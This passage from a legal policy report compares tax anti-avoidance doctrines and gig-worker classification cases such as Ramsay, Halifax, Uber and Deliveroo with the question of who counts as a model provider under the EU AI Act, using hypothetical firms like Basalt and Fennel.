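Under the tax law of the time, shareholders owed no tax when they received shares in a "reorganization". That term covered any transfer of assets to a company that the same shareholders then controlled, including Gregory's. She therefore reported only a capital gain of $76,007.88, the sale price minus her share of the original cost. The tax authority treated the full sale price as a dividend.

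The US Supreme Court agreed with the tax authority. It accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any legal means, and that a real reorganization would have counted regardless of Gregory's motive. But it held that the law covered only the reorganization of a business, and Averill never had any business. Its only function was to transfer the shares from United Mortgage to Gregory.

The Court reached this result by interpreting the statute, so it did not need a separate rule against avoidance. A court could interpret the words "has developed" in the AI Act the same way. If Basalt set up a company for six days to order and release a model, a court could ask whether this is what the legislature meant by having a model developed.

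### Several steps read as one

American courts also use the step transaction doctrine, which lets them ignore the tax effect of each step in a series if the steps together amount to a single transaction (Sancilio, 2016). In *Minnesota Tea* (1938), a company that owed its creditors about $106,000 had sold its assets for shares and cash. The law taxed the company on the cash unless it passed the cash on to its shareholders. The company therefore paid the cash to its shareholders, who had agreed to pay the creditors. The Supreme Court treated the shareholders as a conduit and taxed the company as if it had paid the creditors itself.

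Courts have three tests for deciding whether to treat several steps as one transaction. They may ask whether the parties had bound themselves to take the later steps, whether the earlier steps would have been pointless alone, or whether the parties intended the final result from the start. Intention is usually the easiest for a tax authority to show. A similar doctrine would matter to a fine-tuner that split one large training run into several small ones.

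British courts were slower to look at a series of transactions as a whole. In the 1930s, the Duke of Westminster stopped paying his gardener a wage and promised him the same money under a deed, which made the payments deductible. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, treated them as payments under the deed rather than as wages. Advisers later relied on this decision to sell schemes in which every step was genuine.

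One of those schemes came before the House of Lords in *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981). Ramsay, a farming company, had made a taxable gain of £187,977 by selling a farm and wanted a loss to set against it. In February 1973, it bought shares in Caithmead, a newly formed company, and made it two loans of £218,750, each at 11% interest. The terms allowed Ramsay to lower the rate on one loan and raise the rate on the other by the same amount.

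A week later, Ramsay cut the interest on the first loan to zero and doubled it on the second. This made the second loan worth far more, and Ramsay sold it. Caithmead's shares lost most of their value because the company owed much more on that loan than it had received. Caithmead then went into liquidation and repaid the first loan in full.

| | Ramsay paid | Ramsay received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
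| First loan | £218,750 | £218,750 | none |
| Second loan | £218,750 | £391,481 | gain of £172,731 |
| Caithmead shares | £185,034 | £9,387 | loss of £175,647 |

Ramsay claimed the loss and argued that the gain was exempt. Apart from fees, its real position had changed by less than £3,000. A finance house had supplied the money for the loans and got it back at the end.

The House of Lords accepted that each step was genuine and that taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. But Lord Wilberforce wrote that the Duke of Westminster's case did not oblige a court to look at a transaction "in blinkers". The court could consider the steps together if the parties had planned them that way. On that basis, Ramsay had made neither a gain nor a loss.

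Three years later, the House of Lords applied this approach to a step with lasting effects. As ACCA's *Furniss v Dawson* recounts, the owners of two family companies agreed a price with a buyer but, before selling, exchanged their shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, which then made the sale. The judges ruled that the owners should be taxed as if they had sold directly. The limits of the approach are still unclear. According to Mondaq, Supreme Court justices disagreed about when and how it applies in a 2025 case about the Royal Bank of Canada.

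### The "owner" of an empty building

The British case closest to the provider question is the UK Supreme Court's *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council* (2021), which is about who holds a legal role. In England, the owner of an empty commercial building has to pay business rates, a local property tax, and the law defines the owner as "the person entitled to possession". Some property companies granted short leases to shell companies with no assets or business. The shells became the owners on paper, and the property companies then had them dissolved or put into liquidation. *Hurstwood* was a test case for 55 similar disputes, some worth millions of pounds.

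Although everyone agreed that the leases were valid in property law, the UK Supreme Court refused to treat the shell companies as owners. Parliament had imposed the tax to encourage people to bring empty buildings back into use, so it must have used "owner" to mean the person who could do that. The property companies still could. The judges described the *Ramsay* approach as ordinary statutory interpretation, so it would also be available outside tax law.

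The councils had also asked the Court to "pierce the corporate veil", which means treating a company and the people behind it as one. The judges rejected this argument because business rates build up day by day, so the lease did not help anyone escape an existing debt. They also did not need to pierce the veil, since they could decide the issue by interpreting the word "owner".

In *R (Emeraldshaw Limited) v Sheffield Magistrates' Court* (2025), the Court of Appeal turned this into a test with two conditions. The person with the legal right to possession is the owner unless they both have no real or practical ability to use the right and received it only so that someone could avoid the tax. Emeraldshaw had let a warehouse in Sheffield at a nominal rent to an organisation called Space to Help, and argued that any liability fell on its tenant and that a charity exemption was available. During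 the tenancy, Emeraldshaw fenced off the site, demolished part of it and arranged for new commercial tenants. The court upheld Emeraldshaw's tax bill, although nobody had found an abuse of company or insolvency law of the kind found in the earlier schemes. The UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in *R (on the application of Emeraldshaw Limited) v Sheffield Magistrates' Court* (2026).

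Both conditions would be useful in AI cases. A subsidiary with its own researchers, budget and access to the weights can in practice do a provider's work, even if its parent saves money by using it, while a subsidiary with only a letterbox and a trademark cannot. The comparison with tax law is weaker where the AI Act itself gives weight to a formality, such as a company's name on a high-risk system.

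### The American two-part test

In 2010, Congress wrote the related doctrine of economic substance into section 7701(o) of the US tax code. Under the US Congress' *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010* (2010), a transaction to which the doctrine is relevant has economic substance only if it meets both of these conditions:

- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effects on federal income tax;
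- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from those effects.

Ramsay's scheme would fail both tests. Adding a small profit would not change that, because under the statute an expected profit counts only if it is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit.

Congress also set a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. Preng, Webber and Vasquez call it a strict liability penalty, so an honest belief that the plan was legal is no defence. The Tax Court has held that taxpayers must make the disclosure with their original tax return, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Codified Economic Substance Doctrine*.

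The statute does not define when the doctrine is "relevant", and this has become the main dispute. In 2018, the telecommunications group Liberty Global used a gap between the start dates of two new tax rules. A deduction for dividends from foreign subsidiaries already applied, but the accompanying tax on the subsidiaries' income did not yet apply to some of them. In a four-step plan called Project Soy, the group turned its gain on a foreign business into a deductible dividend. It conceded that three of the steps had no substantial purpose apart from tax. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Liberty Global argued that each step was a basic business transaction, such as forming a company, and that the doctrine was therefore not relevant.

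The Tenth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected this argument by two votes to one. The decision ended a claim for a $110 million refund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026). In August, the full court declined to rehear the case over the dissent of three judges, according to its order in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). The Tax Court, by contrast, held unanimously in *Patel* in November 2025 that a court must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before applying the two conditions.

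Liberty Global wanted the judges to look at each step separately, while the government wanted them to look at the plan as a whole. Rosenberg (2019), in *Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, points out that this choice can determine the result. The same could be true in an AI case, where a licence, a development contract and a transfer of weights might each look ordinary but together leave a model with no provider who can document it.

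### Abuse of rights in EU law

The EU's version of the doctrine began with *Emsland-Stärke* (C-110/99, 2000), a case about potato starch. A German company exported starch products to Switzerland and collected the EU's refund on agricultural exports. The goods cleared Swiss customs and went straight back to Germany, unchanged and by the same means of transport. The company had met the formal conditions for the refund, but the German authorities wanted the money back.

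The Court of Justice held that a national court must find two elements to establish abuse. The objective element is that the purpose of the rules has not been achieved, even though someone has formally met their conditions. The subjective element is an intention to obtain an advantage from the rules by creating those conditions artificially. Evidence that the exporter and the Swiss buyers had worked together could help to prove the intention.

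In *Halifax plc, Leeds Permanent Development Services Ltd and County Wide Property Investments* (2006), the European Court of Justice extended this to value added tax (VAT). Halifax, a British bank, needed new call centres. Businesses can normally reclaim the VAT on their purchases, but Halifax could reclaim less than 5% because banks mostly sell services that are exempt from VAT. It therefore lent money to a subsidiary that could reclaim the tax. That subsidiary ordered the buildings from another subsidiary, which hired the builders. Through leases within the group, Halifax would get its call centres and the group would recover nearly all the VAT.

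The European Court of Justice held that these transactions were still supplies in the legal sense, even if their only purpose was to save tax. But it also held that a company cannot reclaim VAT if doing so would be contrary to the purpose of the rules and objective factors show that the essential aim was a tax advantage. According to isurv's *Halifax plc v Customs & Excise Commissioners*, the authorities must then redefine the transactions to restore the situation that would have existed without the abuse. According to de la Feria's *Reverberation of Legal Principles* (2010), this was the first time the Court referred to a principle of prohibiting abusive practices.

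Later that year, the Court limited this approach in *Cadbury Schweppes* (C-196/04). The British confectionery group had finance subsidiaries in Dublin, where the tax rate was 10%, and the UK wanted to tax the parent company on a subsidiary's profits. The Court held that a member state may restrict a company's freedom to set up elsewhere in the EU only to counter "wholly artificial arrangements" meant to escape national tax. A subsidiary that really does business in Ireland is not artificial, even if the group chose Ireland for its low tax rate. Courts should judge this by facts that outsiders can check, such as the subsidiary's premises, staff and equipment.

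In *Cussens* (C-251/16, 2017), the owners of fifteen Irish holiday homes leased them to a connected company for just over twenty years and immediately leased them back. Within a month, both sides gave up the leases, and the owners then sold the homes. Because the long lease counted as the first supply, VAT was due on the lease but not on the sales. The Court held that the abuse principle applied even though Ireland had no law putting it into effect, because it is a general principle of EU law.

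EU legislation also contains a general anti-abuse rule for corporate tax. Article 6 of Directive 2016/1164 requires member states to ignore an arrangement if it is not genuine and one of its main purposes is to gain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law. An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. Because the tax advantage need only be one of the main purposes, this rule is easier to apply to companies with mixed motives than the test in *Halifax*.

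### Why simple rules need a backstop

Tax systems contain thousands of precise rules but also need vague doctrines. The American legal scholar David Weisbach explained why in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A simple rule gives the right result for common transactions and the wrong one for some rare transactions. In most areas of law this does little harm, because the rare cases stay rare. In tax, advisers look for transactions where the rule fails and sell them to clients. Ramsay, for example, bought its scheme ready-made and only had to supply the size of its gain.

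A legislature could add an exception for every scheme, but the rule would become longer and the exceptions would create new gaps. Weisbach argued for keeping the rule simple and adding a general standard against abuse instead. Most people can then follow the rule without thinking about the standard, which matters only to those who set out to exploit the rule.

The backstop has drawbacks for taxpayers. Levmore notes in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law* that the tax authority can use Weisbach's anti-abuse rules to increase a tax bill, but a taxpayer cannot use them to escape a rule that is too harsh. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* acknowledges that such doctrines can seem at odds with "an objective, 'rule-based' system of taxation". The disagreement over Liberty Global suggests that even well-advised companies cannot always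 predict when a court will apply them.

Weisbach's argument fits the one-third compute threshold fairly well. A small fine-tuner could still rely on a simple division, while the AI Office could deal with a company that arranged its training only to get a low figure. But the argument works only if the simple rule is right in ordinary cases. An anti-abuse rule would not catch a fine-tuner that accidentally made a model misbehave, because that company was not trying to avoid the threshold.

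### The check-the-box rules

The United States has also moved in the other direction. American tax law treats corporations and partnerships differently: a corporation pays tax on its profits and its shareholders pay again on dividends, while a partnership's profits are taxable only in the hands of the partners. Until the end of 1996, an unincorporated business belonged in one group or the other depending on how closely it resembled a corporation. The test came down to four features:

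- whether the business continued when a member died or left;
- whether managers ran it centrally;
- whether the members had limited liability;
- whether they could freely transfer their shares.

A business with at least three of these features counted as a corporation. Lawyers could change most of the features with a few clauses that made little difference in practice, so the test was less about substance than it appeared. A company could keep limited liability and central management, then require the members' consent to transfers and provide that the business would dissolve if a member died. If the members could vote to carry on after a death, the second clause had almost no effect on them. By the mid-1990s, well-advised businesses could in effect choose how to be taxed, while smaller ones paid for advice or made mistakes.

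The Treasury replaced the test with the "check-the-box" rules in December 1996. Since 1997, most unincorporated businesses have been able to choose their classification on a form, and a default applies to those that don't. Companies incorporated under state law and most businesses with publicly traded shares cannot choose. According to Davis Polk, the dissenting judge in *Liberty Global* called these rules "all form and no substance" by design, so a court has no substance to look for. In a report published by Tax Notes (2011), the New York State Bar Association had similarly asked for confirmation that the economic substance doctrine does not apply to choices that the tax code grants.

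The new rules were simpler and fairer to small businesses. But they also let a multinational have the United States ignore a foreign subsidiary that another country still treated as a separate company, and use the mismatch to reduce its taxes.

We draw two conclusions from this for the AI Act. First, a list of factors does not test substance if companies can change the factors without changing how they work. If the AI Office gave weight to which company "owns" a model under the contract, for example, it would probably repeat the American experience. Second, letting companies choose is tolerable only if every option leaves someone with the duty. Partners pay tax on a partnership's profits, so the government still collects something. Companies in an AI supply chain could likewise be allowed to name their provider if the company they chose had to hold the records and be able to test the model,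 but not if they could choose a shell company.

### Could the EU principle reach an AI Act role?

No court appears to have decided whether the abuse principle can make a company a provider under the AI Act, but enforcement has only just begun.

Suppose Basalt sets up a subsidiary, Basalt Release, with no staff and almost no money. Basalt Release orders the model from Basalt, puts its own name on it and offers it in the EU. On paper, Basalt Release is therefore the provider and has all of a provider's duties, but it cannot test the model or pay a fine.

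There is a good case for applying the abuse principle here. It is a general principle of EU law, and the AI Act is EU law. The Court has also applied it outside tax. *Emsland-Stärke* was about farm subsidies, and in *Kratzer* (C-423/15, 2016) the Court held that EU equality law does not protect someone who applies for a job only to claim compensation for discrimination. After *Cussens*, the principle needs no implementing law. Both elements of abuse seem to be present. The AI Act is meant to ensure that the model is documented and tested by someone who understands it, and Basalt Release exists only to keep that duty from falling on Basalt.

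Basalt could reply that the cases are about people who claim something from the law, such as a refund or a deduction, whereas it is only trying to stay outside a definition. *Cussens* is a partial answer, because the owners there wanted to escape a tax on their sales. Still, in the cases it has usually been clear to the Court which normal transaction the parties were avoiding. It is also clear for Basalt Release, since without the shell Basalt would have released the model itself. When Basalt makes a special model for Russet, there may be several normal ways to divide the work, and it is less clear which one a court should restore.

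The principle is of little use against a company that stays within a limit. Even under *Halifax*, businesses may choose a structure that reduces their tax. If Fennel stops training at 32% of the original compute, it stays within the Commission's threshold, and it is hard to say that this defeats the rule's purpose.

Penalties are a more serious obstacle. The European Court of Justice held in *Halifax* that a finding of abuse must not lead to a penalty, which would need "a clear and unambiguous legal basis". The finding can only require the company to repay what it should not have received. Congress wrote a legal basis of this kind into American tax law for its 20% and 40% penalties. The AI Act allows fines on providers, but if Basalt is a provider only because of the abuse principle, it can argue that the Act did not clearly apply to it when it failed to write the documentation.

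We therefore think reclassifying Basalt would be much easier to defend than fining it for past conduct. The AI Office could decide that Basalt is the provider and require it to document and test the model from then on. If Basalt ignored that decision, a later fine would be easier to justify because Basalt would have known what it had to do. Basalt could still challenge the decision in court.

The AI Office could avoid much of this problem by reading the definition in light of its purpose, as the judges read the statutes in *Gregory* and *Hurstwood*, and arguing that it covers Basalt. If a court agreed, Basalt would have been the provider all along and the ordinary rules on fines would apply, although Basalt could still argue that nobody could have foreseen this reading. An express anti-circumvention clause would make the law clearer.

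The limit on penalties matters more for AI than for tax. When a court undoes a VAT scheme, the company repays the money, usually with interest, and the treasury ends up with roughly what it was owed. If the AI Office reclassifies Basalt after a year, it is too late to test the model before the public uses it. Without a fine for that year, Basalt would have delayed its duties and paid only to set up a shell company.

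## How courts classified gig workers despite their contracts

In employment disputes, one of the people who signed the contract asks the court to look past it, whereas tax schemes usually suit everyone who signs and only the tax authority objects. Drivers, couriers and cleaners whose contracts called them self-employed have brought many such employment cases. The judges had to decide how much weight to give a contract written by one side when the law attaches duties to the relationship it describes.

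### What the label was worth

British law divides working people into three categories. Employees have the full set of rights, including protection against unfair dismissal. "Workers" are not employees but personally do work as part of someone else's business, and they get the minimum wage and paid holiday. People who run their own business for their own customers get neither. Statutory holiday is 5.6 weeks a year, which is worth £2,800 to a full-time driver who earns £500 a week.

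*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. It cites European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five platform workers as independent, and that governments lose up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social contributions. In a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, respondents earned under €4 an hour after costs, roughly a third of the minimum wage. Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines from the delivery company Glovo alone.

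Platforms avoid these costs if they are not the employer, so their lawyers wrote contracts that gave them another role. Some contracts described the platform as a technology company that licensed an app, and others described it as an agent that arranged contracts between drivers and passengers. Under both, the driver was an independent business with the passenger as its customer. The agency model also had a tax advantage in Britain, because a single driver usually earns too little to have to charge VAT, while a company of Uber's size must charge it.

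### The car cleaners' contracts

The British approach goes back to the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Autoclenz Limited v Belcher and others* (2011). Twenty valeters who cleaned cars for Autoclenz at an auction site in Derbyshire claimed the minimum wage and holiday pay, although their contracts described them as sub-contractors.

One of them, Paul Huntington, had started in 1991 and worked there almost full time. His first contract did not mention substitutes. In 2007, Autoclenz gave the valeters new documents that let them send someone else to do the work. Under the new terms, the company no longer had to offer work and the valeters no longer had to accept it. Anyone who refused to sign would have received no more work.

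If these terms were genuine, the valeters could not be employees, because an employee has to do the work personally. A right to send a substitute counts against employee status even if nobody ever uses it, so the valeters couldn't win just by showing that they had always done the work themselves. They had to show that the right was never part of the real agreement.

The employment tribunal found that it was not. The site manager accepted that he relied on the valeters to turn up, and they had to tell him in advance if they couldn't. Autoclenz also set the rates of pay, changed them when it wanted, and prepared the invoices that the valeters supposedly sent to it.

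In ordinary contract law, a document is a sham only if all the parties meant it to give a false picture of their rights. The UK Supreme Court considered this test too narrow for employment, where the company can often dictate the terms. It said tribunals should ask what the two sides had actually agreed, taking their bargaining power into account. It also endorsed an earlier judge's warning that "armies of lawyers will simply place substitution clauses" in contracts as a matter of form. The judges expressly left the rules for ordinary commercial contracts unchanged, and most contracts in an AI supply chain are commercial.

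### Uber's contracts

Uber's contracts were harder to challenge in the UK Supreme Court case *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), because the company could argue that its business operated as they described. Uber had about 30,000 drivers in the London area when the employment tribunal heard the case in 2016.

Each driver signed an agreement with Uber BV, the Dutch parent company. It was addressed to "an independent company in the business of providing transportation services", which it called the "Customer", although nearly all the drivers were individuals. Uber BV supplied the app and collected fares on the driver's behalf. Passengers accepted separate terms, under which Uber London took bookings as the driver's agent. After each trip, the app generated an invoice from the driver to the passenger, but Uber never sent it to the passenger.

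The drivers' contract was with another company in the Uber group, and they had no written contract with Uber London. *The Future of Employment*, an academic article on the case, points out that Uber London nonetheless held the licence to operate in London and in practice controlled the drivers in various ways.

Uber London could not become the drivers' agent merely by telling passengers that it was, and there was no evidence that the drivers had authorised it to act for them. The court inferred that Uber London itself promised passengers the rides and hired the drivers to carry them out.

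That would have been enough to decide the case, but the judges also dealt with Uber's broader argument. Uber read *Autoclenz* as allowing a court to disregard a contract only if it differs from what happens in practice, and argued that nothing in how the app worked contradicted the written terms. One of the three Court of Appeal judges had agreed.

The UK Supreme Court answered that the drivers were claiming rights under a statute, not under their contracts. Parliament had given those rights to "workers", whatever anyone had agreed, so the court had to interpret the statute first. The statute is meant to protect people in a subordinate and dependent position from low pay and excessive hours. If courts started with the contract, the company that drafted it could decide whether the law applied to its own drivers.

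The legislation also voids any term that excludes or limits its protection. One of Uber's clauses denied that the company directed or controlled the drivers. The judges held that this clause had no effect because its purpose was to stop drivers from claiming to be workers. Other terms of a written agreement could still serve as evidence.

*Uber* goes further than *Autoclenz*, where the valeters won because their documents were untrue. After *Uber*, even an accurate document may not settle a worker's status.

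### Uber's control over its drivers

The judges emphasised five findings about how Uber controlled the work:

- **Pay.** Uber set the fares and its own fee. Drivers could charge less, but only at their own expense.
- **Terms.** Uber dictated its contract with the drivers and the terms on which they carried passengers.
- **Choice of trips.** Drivers did not learn the destination until they had picked up the passenger. If a driver accepted fewer than about 80% of requests, Uber sent warnings and could eventually log the driver off for ten minutes. An internal Uber document called this a "penalty".
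- **Performance.** Uber vetted the cars, suggested the route and used passengers' ratings to manage drivers. A driver with at least 200 trips and an average below 4.4 out of 5 could eventually lose access to the app.
- **Customers.** Uber prevented drivers from exchanging contact details with passengers, so drivers could not build up customers of their own.

Drivers owned their cars, chose when and where to work, and could drive for competitors. The court nevertheless upheld the tribunal's finding that they were workers whenever they were logged on in their licensed area and willing to accept trips, including while they waited for a passenger.

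The judges contrasted Uber with hotel-booking websites. Those sites also have standard terms, collect payments and publish ratings. But a hotel listed on one still runs its own business, because it sets its own prices and decides what kind of room to offer, and guests choose among the hotels.

### The Deliveroo riders' substitution clause

In November 2016, the Independent Workers Union of Great Britain asked the food delivery company Deliveroo to recognise it for collective bargaining. The union represented riders in Camden and Kentish Town, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration* (2023). The dispute went to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides on union recognition.

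In May 2017, weeks before the committee's hearing, Deliveroo issued a new contract that gave riders a broad right to send a substitute. Riders did not need Deliveroo's approval, according to *Employment status of Deliveroo drivers*, a note by the law firm Birketts. The committee called the right "almost unfettered" and rejected the union's application because riders who could send someone else had not promised to do the work personally.

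The timing was suspicious, so the committee looked at how the clause worked in practice. Few riders used it, since someone who didn't want to work could leave the app off. But some riders did use it, and Deliveroo didn't police its use or object when riders profited from it. The Supreme Court later found that the committee had rigorously scrutinised whether the clause was genuine, according to New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2023).

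By then the appeal concerned only Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to join a trade union. The judges held that the part of this right the union relied on requires an employment relationship, and that the riders did not have one. They considered all the circumstances, including the riders' freedom to reject orders and work for competitors, but the right to send a substitute was critical, as the law firm Freeths explains in *Trade union not recognised in respect of Deliveroo workers* (2023).

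Autoclenz and Deliveroo both issued their substitution clauses shortly before the dispute reached a tribunal, probably for their legal effect. Autoclenz lost because its site depended on the same valeters turning up each day, while Deliveroo won because it really did not mind who delivered the food. A court that looks at substance will therefore still honour a formal feature that matches how the company works, even if the company introduced it for legal reasons.

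The Deliveroo case shows the limits of a test of substance. Deliveroo gave up control over who made each delivery, which it cared little about, but continued to set the fees and run the app. Riders needed better pay just as much whether or not a friend could take over a delivery.

The same could happen if Basalt makes a custom model for Russet under a contract that lets Russet order changes to the training. If Basalt would carry out those orders, the right is evidence that Russet had the model developed, even if Russet never exercised it. If Basalt would refuse, or if nobody at Russet could say what to change, the right exists only in the contract, like the valeters' right to send a substitute.

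### California's ABC test

California's Supreme Court adopted a stricter test in *Dynamex* (2018). The courier company Dynamex had treated its drivers as employees until 2004, then made them independent contractors to save money. California's older test weighed many factors, of which control was the most important. The judges objected that neither side could predict the result, and that a company could exploit the test by varying its working conditions.

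For claims under the state's wage orders, which set minimum pay and working hours, the court therefore presumed that a worker is an employee. To rebut this, the hirer has to prove all of the following:

- **A:** the worker is free from the hirer's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact;
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business;
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

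Condition A combines form and substance. A company meets it only if it has no right under the contract to give the worker orders and does not supervise the work in practice.

Condition B is usually the hardest for a platform to meet. In the court's examples, a shop that calls a plumber to repair a leak does not employ the plumber, but a clothing manufacturer that pays people to sew dresses at home does employ them. Deliveroo's substitution clause would not help it meet this condition, because delivering food is its business. Uber and Lyft argued in 2020 that their real business was software, but a San Francisco judge rejected the argument.

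The state legislature wrote the test into a statute, AB5, which took effect in January 2020 and extended it to other employment rights and unemployment insurance. But the test misclassified some people who really were independent. For instance, a freelance journalist who writes for a newspaper fails condition B. AB5 at first exempted such journalists for up to 35 pieces a year per publication, and the legislature removed that limit in September 2020. Doctors, lawyers and many other professionals also received exemptions, and the ride-hailing and delivery platforms won one in a referendum in November 2020.

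### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, also uses a presumption, but a less precise one. Under Article 5, the law presumes an employment relationship when there are "facts indicating direction and control", unless the platform proves otherwise. The worker therefore needs only enough facts to suggest control, not proof of the whole relationship. Under Article 4, how the work is actually performed matters more than what the contract calls the relationship.

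The Commission's December 2021 proposal would have been easier to apply. It listed five signs of control, such as setting pay or restricting a worker's choice of hours, and any two would have triggered the presumption of employment. The final directive contains no such list. As Global Workplace Law & Policy's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* (2025) explains, each member state must create a presumption that matches its own concept of employment. The same app could therefore meet the conditions in one country but not in another. Member states do not have to apply the presumption in tax, criminal or social security cases.

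Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but only four of the 27 met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status.

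On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli note that the EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late. Until the remaining states act, most platform workers in the EU will rely on existing national law.

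### Proof and predictability

| Method | Who has to prove what | How predictable the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and facts, as in *Uber* | Usually the worker, who has to show how the company controls the work | Low for a new business model, higher once a court has ruled on a similar one |
| One decisive feature, as in *Deliveroo* | The worker has to show a duty to work personally, and a real right of substitution defeats the claim | High once the parties know that the feature is real |
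| ABC test | The hirer has to prove all three conditions | High for a company's core work, lower if the parties dispute what its business is |
| Platform Work Directive | The worker shows signs of control, then the platform has to disprove employment | Varies with national law |

*Uber* took more than four years from the tribunal hearing to the final judgment, and three courts reviewed the tribunal's decision. A company with a slightly different app could still argue that the result does not apply to it. The decisive feature in *Deliveroo*, the right to send a substitute, makes outcomes much easier to predict, but any platform that can tolerate substitutes can design around the test by offering that right.

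A presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, though it doesn't always change the result. British minimum wage law already contains one, and the UK Supreme Court remarked that the burden of proof did not decide *Uber*. Both sides knew how the app worked and disagreed about the legal consequences. In an AI case, the companies would have the training logs and the AI Office would not, so the burden of proof could matter more.

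The ABC test would be too blunt to copy directly. It would treat anyone who built a product on Basalt's model as the model's provider, unless the model was outside the usual course of their business. Willow sells a writing assistant and trains no models, but it would count as a provider because the model is central to its business.

### Control over an AI model

Under the Commission's guidelines, control over a model's weights helps determine who has modified the model, but the guidelines do not define control. *Uber* suggests that a practical way to define it is to list what each company can decide. The table lists these decisions for two versions of Fennel's legal model. In the first, Fennel trains its own licensed copy of the weights. In the second, it uses Basalt's hosted fine-tuning service.

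| What to control | Rough equivalent at Uber | Fennel with its own copy | Fennel on the hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The app, which Uber owned | Fennel | Basalt |
| Training data | The definition of the service | Basalt for the original training, Fennel for the fine-tuning | The same |
| Safeguards | Conduct rules, ratings and warnings | Fennel can change or remove them | Basalt sets them, but Fennel's examples may weaken them |
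| Price | Fares and Uber's fee | Fennel sets the price of its product | Basalt sets the price of requests, Fennel that of its product |
| Updates | Uber's right to change how it calculated fares | Fennel | Basalt can replace or retire the version |
| Access | Log-offs and deactivation | Fennel, within the terms of its licence | Basalt can close Fennel's account |

A court should weigh the factors by the purpose of the law rather than count them. Price mattered a great deal in *Uber* because the drivers were claiming a minimum wage. The AI Act's rules for models cover documentation, copyright, testing and security, so training data, weights and safeguards should count for more. The price of a request is weak evidence of who can describe the training. Access matters mainly because the Commission can restrict or recall a model, and such an order works only if the company that receives it can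 carry it out.

Counting rows would also give the wrong answer for Willow. Basalt sets the price Willow pays for requests, updates the model without asking and can close Willow's account, so Willow may depend on Basalt as much as a driver depends on Uber. But Willow decides what its assistant is for, writes the instructions, sets the assistant's price and has its own customers, so it is more like a hotel on a booking site. Willow's dependence is a reason to make Basalt share information, but it does not make Basalt the assistant's provider.

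The list is more useful for a model that Basalt builds specially for Russet. A court could ask not only who specified and paid for the work, but also who decided on the safeguards and who had to approve updates. If Russet did both, that would support the view that it had the model developed.

One part of the reasoning in *Uber* would have bad effects if applied to AI. Uber argued that it exercised some of its control only because licensing law required it. The judges said this was no reason to give that control less weight. If the AI Office treated Basalt's monitoring for misuse as evidence that Basalt is responsible for Fennel's version, Basalt would have a reason to monitor less. The AI Office could reduce this problem by asking what Basalt can control, whether or not it does. Condition A of the ABC test already works partly this way, because a right to give orders counts even if the hirer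 never uses it.

### Contracts between businesses

Employment law protects one of the parties to the contract. The judges in *Uber* distrusted the written terms because Uber's lawyers had drafted them, few drivers are likely to have read them, and no driver could negotiate them. But Basalt and Russet may be equally strong, with equally good lawyers, and the AI Act mainly protects people outside their contract, such as job applicants, authors whose books were in the training data, and the public.

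Basalt's lawyers could therefore argue that the contract should come first. They could cite *Secret Hotels2* (2014), in which the UK Supreme Court decided whether a website sold hotel rooms itself or acted as the hotels' agent. The court started from the contracts and then checked whether they matched economic reality. In *Uber*, the judges explained their different approach by the purpose of the law. *Secret Hotels2* was about VAT, and VAT law generally lets businesses choose the structure that suits them unless they abuse that freedom.

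We think the AI Act is closer to employment law on this point. A driver at least signed a contract, but an applicant whom Indigo's tool rejects has neither seen nor agreed to Indigo's contract with Basalt. The argument about unequal bargaining power doesn't apply to Basalt and Russet, but the main step in the reasoning in *Uber* does not depend on it. A court can still ask what the legislature meant by "provider" before it reads how two companies describe themselves. Although British judgments do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, that court has similarly treated the wording of employment contracts as relevant but not conclusive.

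The AI Act, however, gives judges less support than British employment law does. It has no general rule invalidating terms designed to avoid it. For rebranded high-risk systems, it even requires courts to respect certain contracts.

Evidence would also be harder to find. Drivers could tell the tribunal about warnings and log-offs because they had experienced them and wanted to win. If Basalt and Russet both benefit from an arrangement that makes neither look like the provider, neither has a reason to report it. Smaller companies may be an exception. If Basalt's standard terms made Willow "the provider" of a model it cannot inspect, Willow would have much the same reason to complain as Uber's drivers did.

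## How platforms responded to reclassification

A ruling on a worker's status covers the business as it stood when the dispute began. The company can then rewrite its contracts, redesign its app, hire subcontractors, pay the fines, campaign for an exemption or leave the country. Platforms have done all of these since 2020, and their choices give some idea of how an AI company might react if a regulator classified it as a provider.

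### Worker status for Uber's British drivers

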